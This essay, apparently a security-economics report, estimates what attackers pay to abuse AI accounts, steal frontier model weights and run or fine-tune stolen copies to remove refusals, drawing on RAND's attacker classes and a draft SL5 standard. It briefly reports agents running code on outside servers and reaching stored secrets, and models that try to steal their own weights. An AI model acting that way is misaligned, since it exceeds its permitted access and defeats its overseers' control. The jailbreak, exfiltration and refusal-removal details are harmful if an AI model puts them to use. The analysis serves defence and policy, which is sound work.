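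A reseller that hides an attacker's identity can also read every prompt and answer, and may leak or sell them. This hardly matters to a spammer, but an intelligence service might prefer that Anthropic see its requests rather than a criminal who sells records. Some state-linked groups avoid resellers by building their own pools of accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups linked to China that used automated sign-ups and account-pooling software, which also protects them from bans. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that another suspected Chinese group runs AI models inside cloud systems it has already broken into. The victim supplies the computing power, and no model provider sees the requests.

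The owner of a stolen account may also notice a strange charge and cancel the key, which is probably why the $60-a-month service has announced several outages. An account in the name of a person who doesn't exist has no victim to complain, but the attacker has to pay for the identity and find a way to cover the token charges.

### What checks, limits and bans add

Anthropic asks new customers for a phone number, a credit card and a matching billing address. In April 2026 it also began asking some of them for a government photo ID and a live selfie. These checks make false accounts more expensive, but attackers can still get them because forgers sell documents and recruiters pay real people to pass the checks.

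Public prices for false identities vary by a factor of a hundred:

- Kasada counted 13.2 million accounts sold as "verified" or with similar labels in the first quarter of 2026, for $24.6 million in total, or about $1.86 each. The count covers all kinds of websites, and many of the accounts may have passed nothing stricter than a phone check.
- Qian's closest precedent for a live biometric check is the black market in iris scans for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, where sellers charged less than $30.
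- One forger in Kasada's report charges around $200 for a complete invented Canadian identity, and another $200 for postal verification, a physical bank card and a phone SIM.

None of these prices is for an AI account that has passed a selfie check, and there seems to be no reliable public figure for one.

Usage limits cap what the attacker gets from each account. In the May 2026 case, the attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service began to slow them down. About a third of the requests on the taxi company's account failed, probably for the same reason, but the bill came to nearly $14,000. A spending cap is a firmer limit, and OpenAI and Anthropic let customers set one on each key. Some providers log out the users of an account that seems hijacked and delete its payment card. Customers can also restrict a key to certain network addresses or use keys that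 expire quickly.

These measures catch heavy users more easily than light ones. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig said that a thief who uses two billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, while one who uses few might never show up on the bill.

An attacker who is banned loses the account and some time. Qian says that a reseller's suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. Providers have a financial reason to make replacements more expensive, because they pay for the computing power that every fake trial account uses. Fortune (2026) reports that free-trial abuse pushed one startup's cost of acquiring a customer to $500. Ending free trials would stop this but slow the company's growth. Okta recommends that providers require passkeys, which are logins tied to a particular device, and says it has not yet seen them in any sign-up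 fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters have had little reason to defeat passkeys while so many services don't require them.

### Spreading an account's cost over its use

An account that the provider will eventually close is like a tool that wears out, and its price belongs in the running cost. Let A be what a new account costs the attacker, T the number of tokens in millions that it serves before the provider closes it, and p what the attacker pays the provider per million tokens. Then

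running cost per million tokens = p + A ÷ T

For a stolen key or a free credit, p is zero and the account is the whole expense.

Estimates of T are scarce. Anthropic's figures for the campaigns to copy Claude work out to roughly 670 exchanges per account, or about two million tokens if we assume 3,000 tokens per exchange. This average is only a rough guide to an account's lifetime, because the operators may have abandoned some accounts early and others may still have been open when Anthropic found them.

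This table shows A ÷ T for three account prices, taken from the identity prices above and rounded, and three lifetimes:

| Cost of one account | 2 million tokens before a ban | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| $30 | $15.00 | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| $200 | $100.00 | $20.00 | $2.00 |

If the provider charges $10 per million tokens, a $2 account that lasts for two million tokens adds a negligible 10% to that price. A $200 account that lasts as long adds ten times the provider's price.

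The free-credit reseller in Okta's example sells tokens for 5–15% of the official price, so a $100 credit brings in $5 to $15. The reseller profits on the tokens only if each account costs less than that. A $30 identity check on every account would put this reseller out of business, unless one identity can open several accounts or the reseller also sells its customers' data. The check wouldn't affect resellers that rely on stolen keys, because the victim has already passed it.

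Accounts used to search for a jailbreak probably last less time. The example in the jailbreak section took 1,750 attempts and cost $88 in tokens. If the provider closes an account after 50 such attempts, the attacker needs 35 accounts, which adds $70 at $2 each or $7,000 at $200 each. If it closes an account after ten attempts, the attacker needs 175, which adds $350 or $35,000. These limits are assumptions, but the calculation shows that a provider needs both quick bans and strict identity checks. A provider that bans after ten attempts but accepts $2 identities raises the cost of the search from $88 to $438, which most attackers could still afford.

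An attacker who buys from a reseller pays a flat fee, and the reseller replaces closed accounts. For $60 a month, the attacker may be able to run the whole search for a jailbreak on other people's keys, though a reseller is likely to drop a customer whose accounts keep getting closed. Once the attacker has a jailbreak that the filters don't recognise, the provider has much less reason to close the account, and an attacker who then asks only a few questions a day may never need another one.

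## What does it cost to steal the weights?

Stolen accounts have market prices, but there is no known market in stolen frontier weights, so the closest substitute for a price is an estimate of who could steal them and what they would need. The most widely used estimate is RAND's from 2024, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, and six were government specialists in information security. The others came from the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats.

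### Five classes of attacker

RAND groups attacks by operational capacity, which combines the people, time and money behind an operation with what the attacker already has:

| Class | Typical example | People | Time | Budget | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
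| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the company |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State powers and access built up over decades |

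The figures define each class, and the examples only illustrate it. The classes mark points on a continuous scale, and each can do everything the classes below it can. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5.

OC3 covers both criminal syndicates and senior researchers who turn against their company. The researchers have far less money and hacking skill than the syndicates, but they can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups the two because defending well against either takes a similar investment, although the defences overlap only partly.

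The budgets are ceilings on the size of an operation, not the price of a successful theft. They also exclude large costs. For example, an OC4 operation uses 100 people for a year on $10 million. That is $100,000 per person, which would barely cover the salaries of experienced staff in a rich country, so the infrastructure must come from outside the budget.

### How RAND scored the ways in

RAND's 38 ways to steal weights fall into nine categories. For each one, the experts estimated how likely an attacker from each class was to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. RAND publishes the individual scores, and averaging them by category gives this:

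| Category | Ways in | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
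| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

These scores are rough, and averages of them are rougher. An amateur has more than a 20% chance of success with ten of the 38 attack methods, an OC3 attacker with 29 and an OC5 attacker with all of them. An OC5 attack costs up to 100 times as much as an OC4 attack, but is only slightly more likely to succeed in the categories that involve ordinary hacking, because the scores there are already high. The gain is largest in human intelligence, access to isolated networks and physical access, because an attacker with $1 billion can place people and equipment where one with $10 million can't.

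The experts counted an attack as a success if it moved the thief one useful step closer to the weights, so these scores are not the chance of getting the weights. If a theft needs three steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 51%, assuming the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each. The experts also imagined a technology company with only basic security, which most AI companies have presumably improved on since.

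The experts largely agreed on what OC1 to OC3 attackers, such as criminals, can do, but differed widely on states (OC4 and OC5) and on anything outside ordinary computer hacking. Most of them commented on only a minority of the ways in, so RAND's scores are a judgement of where opinion centred, not a calculated average. RAND puts the number of ways in that only states can manage at about a dozen in its report's summary and eight in a later chapter, but its published scores show nine.

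### Why a price per break-in misleads

Security specialists often estimate how hard a system is to attack from the price of the tools needed. RAND gives the example of an estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to take over a computer through a flaw in the Chrome browser. That price is a reasonable guide for an attacker who would buy the tool for one job, but a state uses each of its tools many times, so its cost per attack is lower.

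The difference is easy to write down. Let K be the cost of building a capability, n the number of operations that share it, m the extra cost of one more operation, and q the chance that the operation succeeds. Then

expected cost per successful theft = (K ÷ n + m) ÷ q

Suppose the capability costs $500,000, and each operation costs another $200,000 and has a one in four chance of success. The average cost per success is $2.8 million for an attacker who uses the tool once and $840,000 for a state that spreads it over 50 operations. Only the $500,000 comes from RAND. A company can't reduce the number of other targets the state uses the tool on, so it has to raise the cost of each operation (m) or lower its chance of success (q).

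A state also risks exposing a secret tool with each use, and once the software maker fixes the flaw, the state loses the tool for every later target. An agency may therefore save its best tools for targets that justify the risk, and the weights of a leading model may well be one.

The OC4 figure is also small compared with state budgets. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on its own operations. That would cover 40 to 80 OC4 operations a year even at full price. RAND believes that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations of this size every year, so they could aim one at an AI company without giving up much else.

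A state that has the money to steal weights may still fear retaliation or a diplomatic crisis, and RAND asked its experts to consider whether an attacker would be willing, as well as able, to go ahead. RAND also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company whose own government is prepared to use legal or physical force against it would have a much harder time protecting its weights.

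### How well the developers are protected now

RAND defines five security levels to match the five attacker classes. A system at SL3 can likely stop OC3 attackers, and one at SL4 can likely stop most OC4 attackers. RAND's wording for SL5 is weaker, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be at SL3 at best, based on security reviews that the Financial Times reported on in December 2026. Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). The reviews' ratings come from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed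 hackers*.

Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). It also said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission about its own security is better evidence than a reassurance would be because it goes against Anthropic's interest, but the claim about its competitors does not go against that interest. The admission also fits Rosen's assessment, because RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals.

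Taken at face value, these accounts suggest that an outside operation would need a budget between $1 million and $10 million, the OC3 and OC4 ceilings, and access to a state's infrastructure to have a realistic chance against either company. If one in four $10 million operations succeeds, each successful theft costs an average of $40 million. A state that already owns the tools would pay less. Because neither company seems to meet SL3 in full, an insider or a very capable criminal group might also steal the weights for under $1 million.

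This range is rough because it depends on ratings that outsiders can't inspect, and because a company can be well above SL3 in one area and below it in another. RAND warns that attackers often need only one way in, so the weakest area may matter most.

In letters published in April, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) asked nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whether they can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. It also asked how they manage insider threats and whether they have a policy of telling the US government about security threats they detect.

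### What stopping the strongest attackers would take

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of what SL5 might look like in practice, written for a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. This first version covers only the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

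Under the draft, the model stays on a network with no outside connection. The weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, so researchers experiment on the wider isolated network instead. The company's offices would need to follow the same rules if staff there use the network.

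The buildings would follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle their most sensitive secrets. These rooms have no wireless devices, no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding that stops radio signals from escaping. Interlocking doors control entry, and at least two people with the highest of five clearance levels must be present at all times. Everyone else needs an escort. At least two people, including one with the highest clearance, must approve operations on the weights.

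Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips fall short of their security requirements and that chipmakers need years to add the missing features, so developers have to influence the designs early. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between buildings against a determined state. If the links can't be secured, companies that train one model across several sites may have to carry data between them on encrypted drives or give up multi-site training.

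A company can't sell access to a model on an isolated network, because customers couldn't reach it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose most valuable model does AI research for the company itself, and which can therefore keep the model off the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was not yet feasible, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop.

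Rosen expects stronger protection to slow the companies down, because it means isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access. The companies would have to work under these restrictions every day, while an attacker has to fund only an attempt. This probably explains much of the gap between the protection the companies have and what they would need under RAND's framework. Anne Neuberger, a former senior National Security Agency official, told the Financial Times that the companies should be required to do more. RAND lists her among the experts it thanks, so her view is not entirely independent of its framework.

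### Why the size of the file helps the defender

A thief who copies terabytes of weights over a network has to keep the connection open for the whole transfer. At one megabyte per second, each terabyte takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

| Outbound speed | 1 terabyte | 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 15.8 years |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 1.6 years |
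| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 58 days |
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 13.9 hours |

The speed in the bottom row is roughly that of a fast home internet connection, and a data centre has far more capacity. The model's size therefore gives little protection unless the company limits how quickly data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues want a limit built into the hardware around each enclave, because it would hold even if every other defence failed and nobody noticed the theft. At 10 kilobytes per second, the model would be obsolete before the thief finished copying it.

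However, the limit has to leave room for the model's legitimate output, which can be large. A token of plain text takes up about four bytes, so a company that generates a trillion tokens a day for its customers sends out about 46 megabytes per second in answers alone, which is fast enough to transfer a terabyte in six hours. If the limit were only 10% above this traffic, the spare capacity could still carry a terabyte in two and a half days.

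Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. They suggest reducing that output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning. This is practical for a company's internal research model. For a popular commercial model, the company would have to raise the limit on outgoing data to serve its customers, so selling access makes theft easier to hide.

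Larger models are easier to protect by limiting outbound data, and RAND expected models to keep growing. But those limits only cover networks. A drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket, so a strict limit gives an attacker more reason to recruit somebody who can enter the building. The draft standard's two-person rule addresses that risk, but the standard also requires encrypted drives for large transfers between enclaves, and those drives need protection too.

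The size of the weights also doesn't protect the knowledge behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same framework to research ideas and training methods, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. These insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal one. An attacker with those insights still has to pay for training, but a state with enough computing power might prefer them to weights that will be out of date in a year.

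### Insiders, suppliers and AI

Insiders already have some of the access that an outsider has to pay for. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk, though they disagreed about much else. A theft by an employee may cost almost no money, although the employee risks prison. A state that offered an insider $1 million would spend a tenth of an OC4 budget.

Bribing employees is less likely to work if two people must approve an action. If one employee in ten would accept an offer, and the attacker needs two particular employees, the chance that both accept is one in a hundred, assuming they decide independently. The attacker also has to approach two people instead of one, and either might report it. RAND's simpler advice in 2024 was to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights and to keep copies on only a few monitored systems. It said companies could do most of this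 within about a year.

Suppliers add to the risk because a company can't fully control their security. Fireworks AI, which hosts and runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, was breached twice in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a well-known criminal group carried out the first breach. In the second, attackers got into an outside cloud provider and from there reached Fireworks' development machines. The company says it lost billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data." UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that in some cases the attackers reached partially created AI models.

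None of this shows that anyone obtained frontier weights, but it does show that financially motivated criminals, the kind of attacker RAND puts in OC3, got into a company that handles other people's models. Frontier developers have similar exposure. In October 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #192* that friendly testers had reached Anthropic's workplace messaging system, Slack, through flaws in third-party products. Messages are not weights, but RAND says they can contain valuable research insights.

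Capable AI systems could lower the cost of theft more broadly, because RAND defines its classes mostly by the number and skill of the people involved. If software can do the work of several experienced hackers, a lone professional on an OC2 budget starts to resemble an OC3 team. Such software may already be free to download. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) covers a September report in which Anthropic claimed that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could hack about as well as Mythos, its own line of models known for hacking. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer and stands to benefit from warnings about open-weight models, so the claim needs independent testing.

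In a July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and also accessed hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The agents used OpenAI's computing power and started from inside its systems, so the attack is weaker evidence of what an outsider could achieve. It is more worrying as an example of a model acting as an insider. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that try to steal their own weights as a threat, but leave specific defences against them to a later draft.

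AI should lower costs most for running unauthorised code and compromising credentials, where OC2 and OC4 attackers differ mainly in skill and time. It helps much less with placing an agent in a company or getting into a guarded building, where RAND's scores show OC5 attackers with the largest advantage over everyone else. AI may therefore do more to raise criminals to the level of an ordinary state operation than to the level of a top-priority one.

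Encryption could be an exception. US officials disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software that can break some widely used encryption standards, according to Gupta. RAND gave its lowest scores for strong attackers to the category that covers undermining access controls, which depend partly on encryption. The SL5 draft also relies on encryption to protect links between buildings and drives in transit. American agencies said in December 2026 that the danger was not immediate or widespread, and defenders can move to newer standards. But RAND's experts gave their scores before anybody had this software, and even then they marked seven of the 38 ways in as likely to change very quickly.

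AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Nobody has shown whether attackers or defenders gain more at an AI company, and the answer may depend on how quickly the company fixes the flaws its own models find.

### The public record of theft

Both leaks that RAND counts began with copies a developer had given to outsiders. Meta shared its 2023 model with researchers who applied for it, and someone posted the files online. Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer. We can learn more from these cases about trusting partners than about breaking into a data centre, since the leakers paid practically nothing to get the models.

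The Fireworks breaches, which involved unfinished models at a hosting company, are the closest public case since then. No developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights.

The lack of publicly known thefts is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and an intelligence service has good reason to keep the theft secret. Suppose you thought there was a 20% chance that some state had already stolen a frontier model, and a 10% chance that the public would learn of such a theft. Hearing nothing should lower your estimate only to about 18%. If the chance of the public learning of it were 50%, your estimate should fall to about 11%.

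RAND's interviews suggest that the lower detection rate is more accurate for state attackers, because most of the major state attacks its experts knew of had stayed secret. RAND also cites breaches of organisations that invest heavily in security, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. AI companies are unlikely to be better protected than all of them.

The lack of reported thefts is stronger evidence about criminal groups, which would probably try to sell stolen weights, publish them or demand a ransom. Any of these would be hard to hide for long. Criminals have openly traded stolen accounts for several years, but there is no comparable trade in weights, which suggests that OC3 attackers have rarely, if ever, obtained them. This doesn't show that they couldn't, because an ordinary criminal may have little use for several terabytes of weights that need expensive hardware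 to run.

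## What does it take to run and adapt stolen weights?

A thief who has copied the weights has a very large file of numbers and no working model yet. RAND argued in 2024 that the rest is easy, because the thief needs only two more things: computing power for inference and the model's architecture. RAND put inference at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, or $5 per million. (RAND also gives the price as about $0.0065 per word. At its own ratio of four tokens to three words, that is the price of a thousand words.)

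If RAND is right, the break-in is nearly the whole cost of theft. Its $5 figure is reasonable for a company with thousands of users, but far too low for a thief who keeps a server for one or two people. The thief would also be missing more than the architecture.

### How much hardware the file needs

Developers don't publish the size of their closed models, so an open-weight model has to stand in for one. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. The model has about 1.05 trillion weights and uses a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. According to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, each token passes through four of 128 experts and one that all tokens share, so it uses about 49 billion weights, under 5% of the total. The model is a better guide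 to a closed model's size than to its ability, since it came only fifth among open-weight models on a general index of intelligence (Lautier, *Mistral Large 4*).

Processing a token may require any expert, so the whole model has to stay in memory. The main release stores each weight in one byte, for a total of about 1.05 terabytes. The memory has to be on accelerators (GPUs), the specialised chips that do the calculations. Eight NVIDIA H200 chips hold 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total, which looks like just enough.

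It isn't enough in practice, because the model also needs working memory for every conversation in progress. The trade blog Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) cites a guide that puts the weights at about 128 gibibytes (137 gigabytes) per chip, which leaves less than four gigabytes on each H200. The makers of vLLM, a free program for serving models, have confirmed the following set-ups:

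| Hardware | Total memory | Version that runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 NVIDIA H200 chips | 2.3 TB | One byte per weight |
| 8 NVIDIA B200 chips | 1.4 TB | About half a byte per weight |
| 8 NVIDIA B300 chips | 2.1 TB | One byte per weight |
| 8 AMD MI350X chips | 2.3 TB | One byte per weight |

A thief can save memory by storing each weight less precisely. Mistral's own version with half a byte per weight takes up 610 gigabytes, and the company reports no loss of accuracy on the tests it lists. According to Lautier, Mistral asks for four B200 or B300 chips to run it.

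Others have compressed the model much further. *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes software for running models privately, describes a 378-gigabyte copy that keeps 95% "top-1 accuracy" and a 223-gigabyte copy that keeps 91%. This appears to measure how often the copy and the original agree on the most likely next token. Disagreeing on one token in 20 may do no harm in an email, but it could ruin a long program. The figures are Unsloth's own, and agreement on single tokens is weak evidence of how well a copy handles tasks that take hours.

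Compressed copies run on cheap equipment. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that Hugging Face ran Large 4 on one Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. The copy must have been compressed, since the full model would not fit in that memory. That speed is about 11 words a second, so one person could comfortably hold a conversation with it.

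A closed frontier model may be much larger than this. With five times as many weights, at one byte each, it would take up 5.25 terabytes and need at least three of the B300 servers in the table.

### What each token costs

Digital Matters calculates that a rented eight-chip server would have to write about 17,000 tokens a second, day and night, to match the $2.10 per million output tokens that Mistral charges on its own API. That implies a rent of about $129 an hour, or $16 per chip. In general,

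cost per million tokens = H ÷ (0.0036 × S)

where H is the hourly rent and S is the number of tokens the server writes per second. (There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so one token a second makes 0.0036 million tokens an hour.) The next table applies this to a server whose users each receive 40 tokens a second. The speeds are assumptions, and so is the lower rent of $40 an hour, which stands for a thief who finds chips at $5 an hour each.

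| Users at once | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens at $129 an hour | Cost per million tokens at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $896 | $278 |
| 10 | 400 | $90 | $28 |
| 100 | 4,000 | $9.00 | $2.80 |
| 425 | 17,000 | $2.10 | $0.65 |

The cost per token falls so steeply with use because the thief pays for the whole machine even when most of it is idle. Mixture-of-experts models make this worse for a small user, because they need enough memory for a trillion weights but do only as much calculation as a 49-billion-weight model. RAND's $5 per million tokens is therefore a reasonable figure for a busy server, and Mistral, which presumably covers its costs, charges less than half that. A thief who reserves the server for one person pays about 180 times RAND's figure.

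The comparison with $2.10 somewhat understates what the thief would otherwise pay for the API, because it counts only the tokens the model writes. Mistral also charges $0.70 per million tokens the model reads, and programs that search through code or documents read far more than they write. At eight input tokens for each output token, the API costs $7.70 per million output tokens. The server would then break even at about 4,700 output tokens a second, provided it could also read eight times as many.

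Closed models also cost more than Mistral's. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) gives Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.6 as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At $25, the $129-an-hour server would break even on output alone at about 1,400 tokens a second, or 36 users. This assumes Opus is no bigger than Large 4, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

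Price per token matters less to a thief with a short job, who can rent the server for only as long as the job takes. Ten hours cost $1,290, compared with about $94,000 for a full month. Transferring the weights to the server at 100 megabytes per second takes nearly three hours, which adds about $380.

The thief can also keep the total down by using the Apple computer. If it costs $10,000 and runs nonstop for a year, it generates about 473 million tokens at a cost of $21 per million. Mistral would sell the same number of tokens for about $1,000, so the thief pays ten times as much for privacy and gets a degraded copy.

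Electricity is a minor expense. For the older and smaller Mistral Large 3, NVIDIA claims more than five million tokens a second per megawatt on its GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. At that rate, a million tokens take about 0.06 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than one cent. This is the chip maker's best case, but even at a hundredth of that efficiency, the power for a million tokens would cost well under a dollar.

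### What the weights file leaves out

RAND's second requirement, the architecture, is partly visible in the weight file. Weights are stored in blocks, and the number and shape of the blocks show how many layers the network has and how wide they are. Some choices can't be read from the blocks. The files of a model like Large 4 would show that it has 128 experts, but the number each token uses, four, is normally stored elsewhere as a setting.

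The thief also needs the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model reads, and the exact format the developer used to mark questions, answers and tool requests during training. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a recipe for serving the earlier model, specifies a format for each of these. The files are tiny, so a thief who can copy a terabyte of weights can probably copy them too. A thief who gets only the weights has to reconstruct them by experiment.

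The software that runs the model is a larger gap. With an open-weight model, much of this work is finished before anyone downloads the file. The vLLM recipe starts Mistral Large 3 with a single command, and Unsloth thanks Mistral for giving it access to Large 4 in time for the release. Nobody publishes a recipe for a closed model, so a thief can adapt the free programs if the stolen model resembles the open ones, but has to write the missing pieces if it doesn't.

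Getting the model to run is easier than getting it to run cheaply. NVIDIA claims that the GB200 NVL72 gives up to ten times the performance of the H200 on Mistral Large 3, partly because of NVIDIA software that reads the prompt and writes the answer as separate jobs. NVIDIA still expected further speed-ups after release. Mistral found that the half-byte version of the model ran much faster than the one-byte version on B200 chips but no faster on older ones, and that it performed worse when conversations passed 64,000 tokens. Mistral and NVIDIA worked together on all of this, so a thief working alone with older chips could easily pay several times the prices in the table.

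Running stolen weights is harder when the developer uses chips it designs itself, as Google does with Gemini. The weights would be the same numbers on any machine, but the code that runs them fast on Google's chips would be of little use on NVIDIA's.

Faults can also be hard to notice. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described three bugs in its serving systems that had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. At its peak, one bug affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic struggled to find the causes even with the original code, its own tests and customer complaints. A thief might not realise that a mediocre answer came from a faulty set-up. If the model is on sale, the thief can open an ordinary account and compare answers, but can't do this for an unreleased model.

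There seems to be no public count of how many people this work takes. One experienced engineer could probably get a server running a well-supported open-weight model within days. For a stolen closed model, a reasonable guess is a team of five for a year. At $300,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million, more than the $1.1 million rent on one eight-chip server for the same year. Together these are about a quarter of the $10 million budget that RAND allows for an ordinary state operation, and a state would already employ many of these people. A criminal group would have more trouble recruiting them, since few people have the skills and most of them can earn a good salary legally.

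Powerful results often depend on tools around the model as well. Mozilla credits Anthropic's Mythos with identifying 271 bugs in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Pesoli and colleagues point out that Mozilla built a system for this on top of its existing testing equipment. The system ran many copies of the model in parallel, tested suspected bugs, removed duplicates and passed the rest to Mozilla's engineers. Neither stolen weights nor plain API access comes with such a system, so a thief and a paying account holder would both need their own to use the model well.

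### Removing refusals and adding skills

A stolen copy lacks the provider's filters but keeps the model's refusal training. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refuses 51%, the lowest. These rates are for the models as released, before anyone has tried to change them.

Changing stolen weights is cheap. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reported cutting refusals to about 1% for less than $200, with little loss of general ability. A trillion-weight model would cost more to change than that 70-billion-weight one because it needs far more memory, and training takes more memory than inference. If the job took four of the $129-an-hour servers for a day, it would cost about $12,400. Five attempts would still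 cost less than renting a single server for a month.

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model learned the dangerous material in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The resulting models still lacked knowledge of the subject after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the equivalent of more than 2,000 books. Gathering that much good material would be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They were also tiny by frontier standards, and a larger model may be able to work out some of the removed information by reasoning.

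Teaching a model new skills is much harder than making it compliant. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer because it was deciding whether gpt-oss was safe to release, but the result is informative because the team had far more expertise than most attackers. Expert training on a weaker model did not make up for starting with a better one, which is a reason for attackers to steal the better model.

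Three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. That benchmark has the model complete jobs by typing commands into a computer. Mistral had trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips. If it used all of them for the extra three weeks, the rent would have been about $31 million at $16 per chip per hour, or $10 million at $5. Mistral doesn't say how many it used, so the real figure may be much lower, but even a tenth of $31 million would be 250 times the $12,400 for removing refusals. Such training also needs thousands of practice tasks with reliable ways to mark them. A thief who wants better hacking would have to build those, or wait for the developer to do the work and steal the next version.

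### Does expensive inference make weights less worth stealing?

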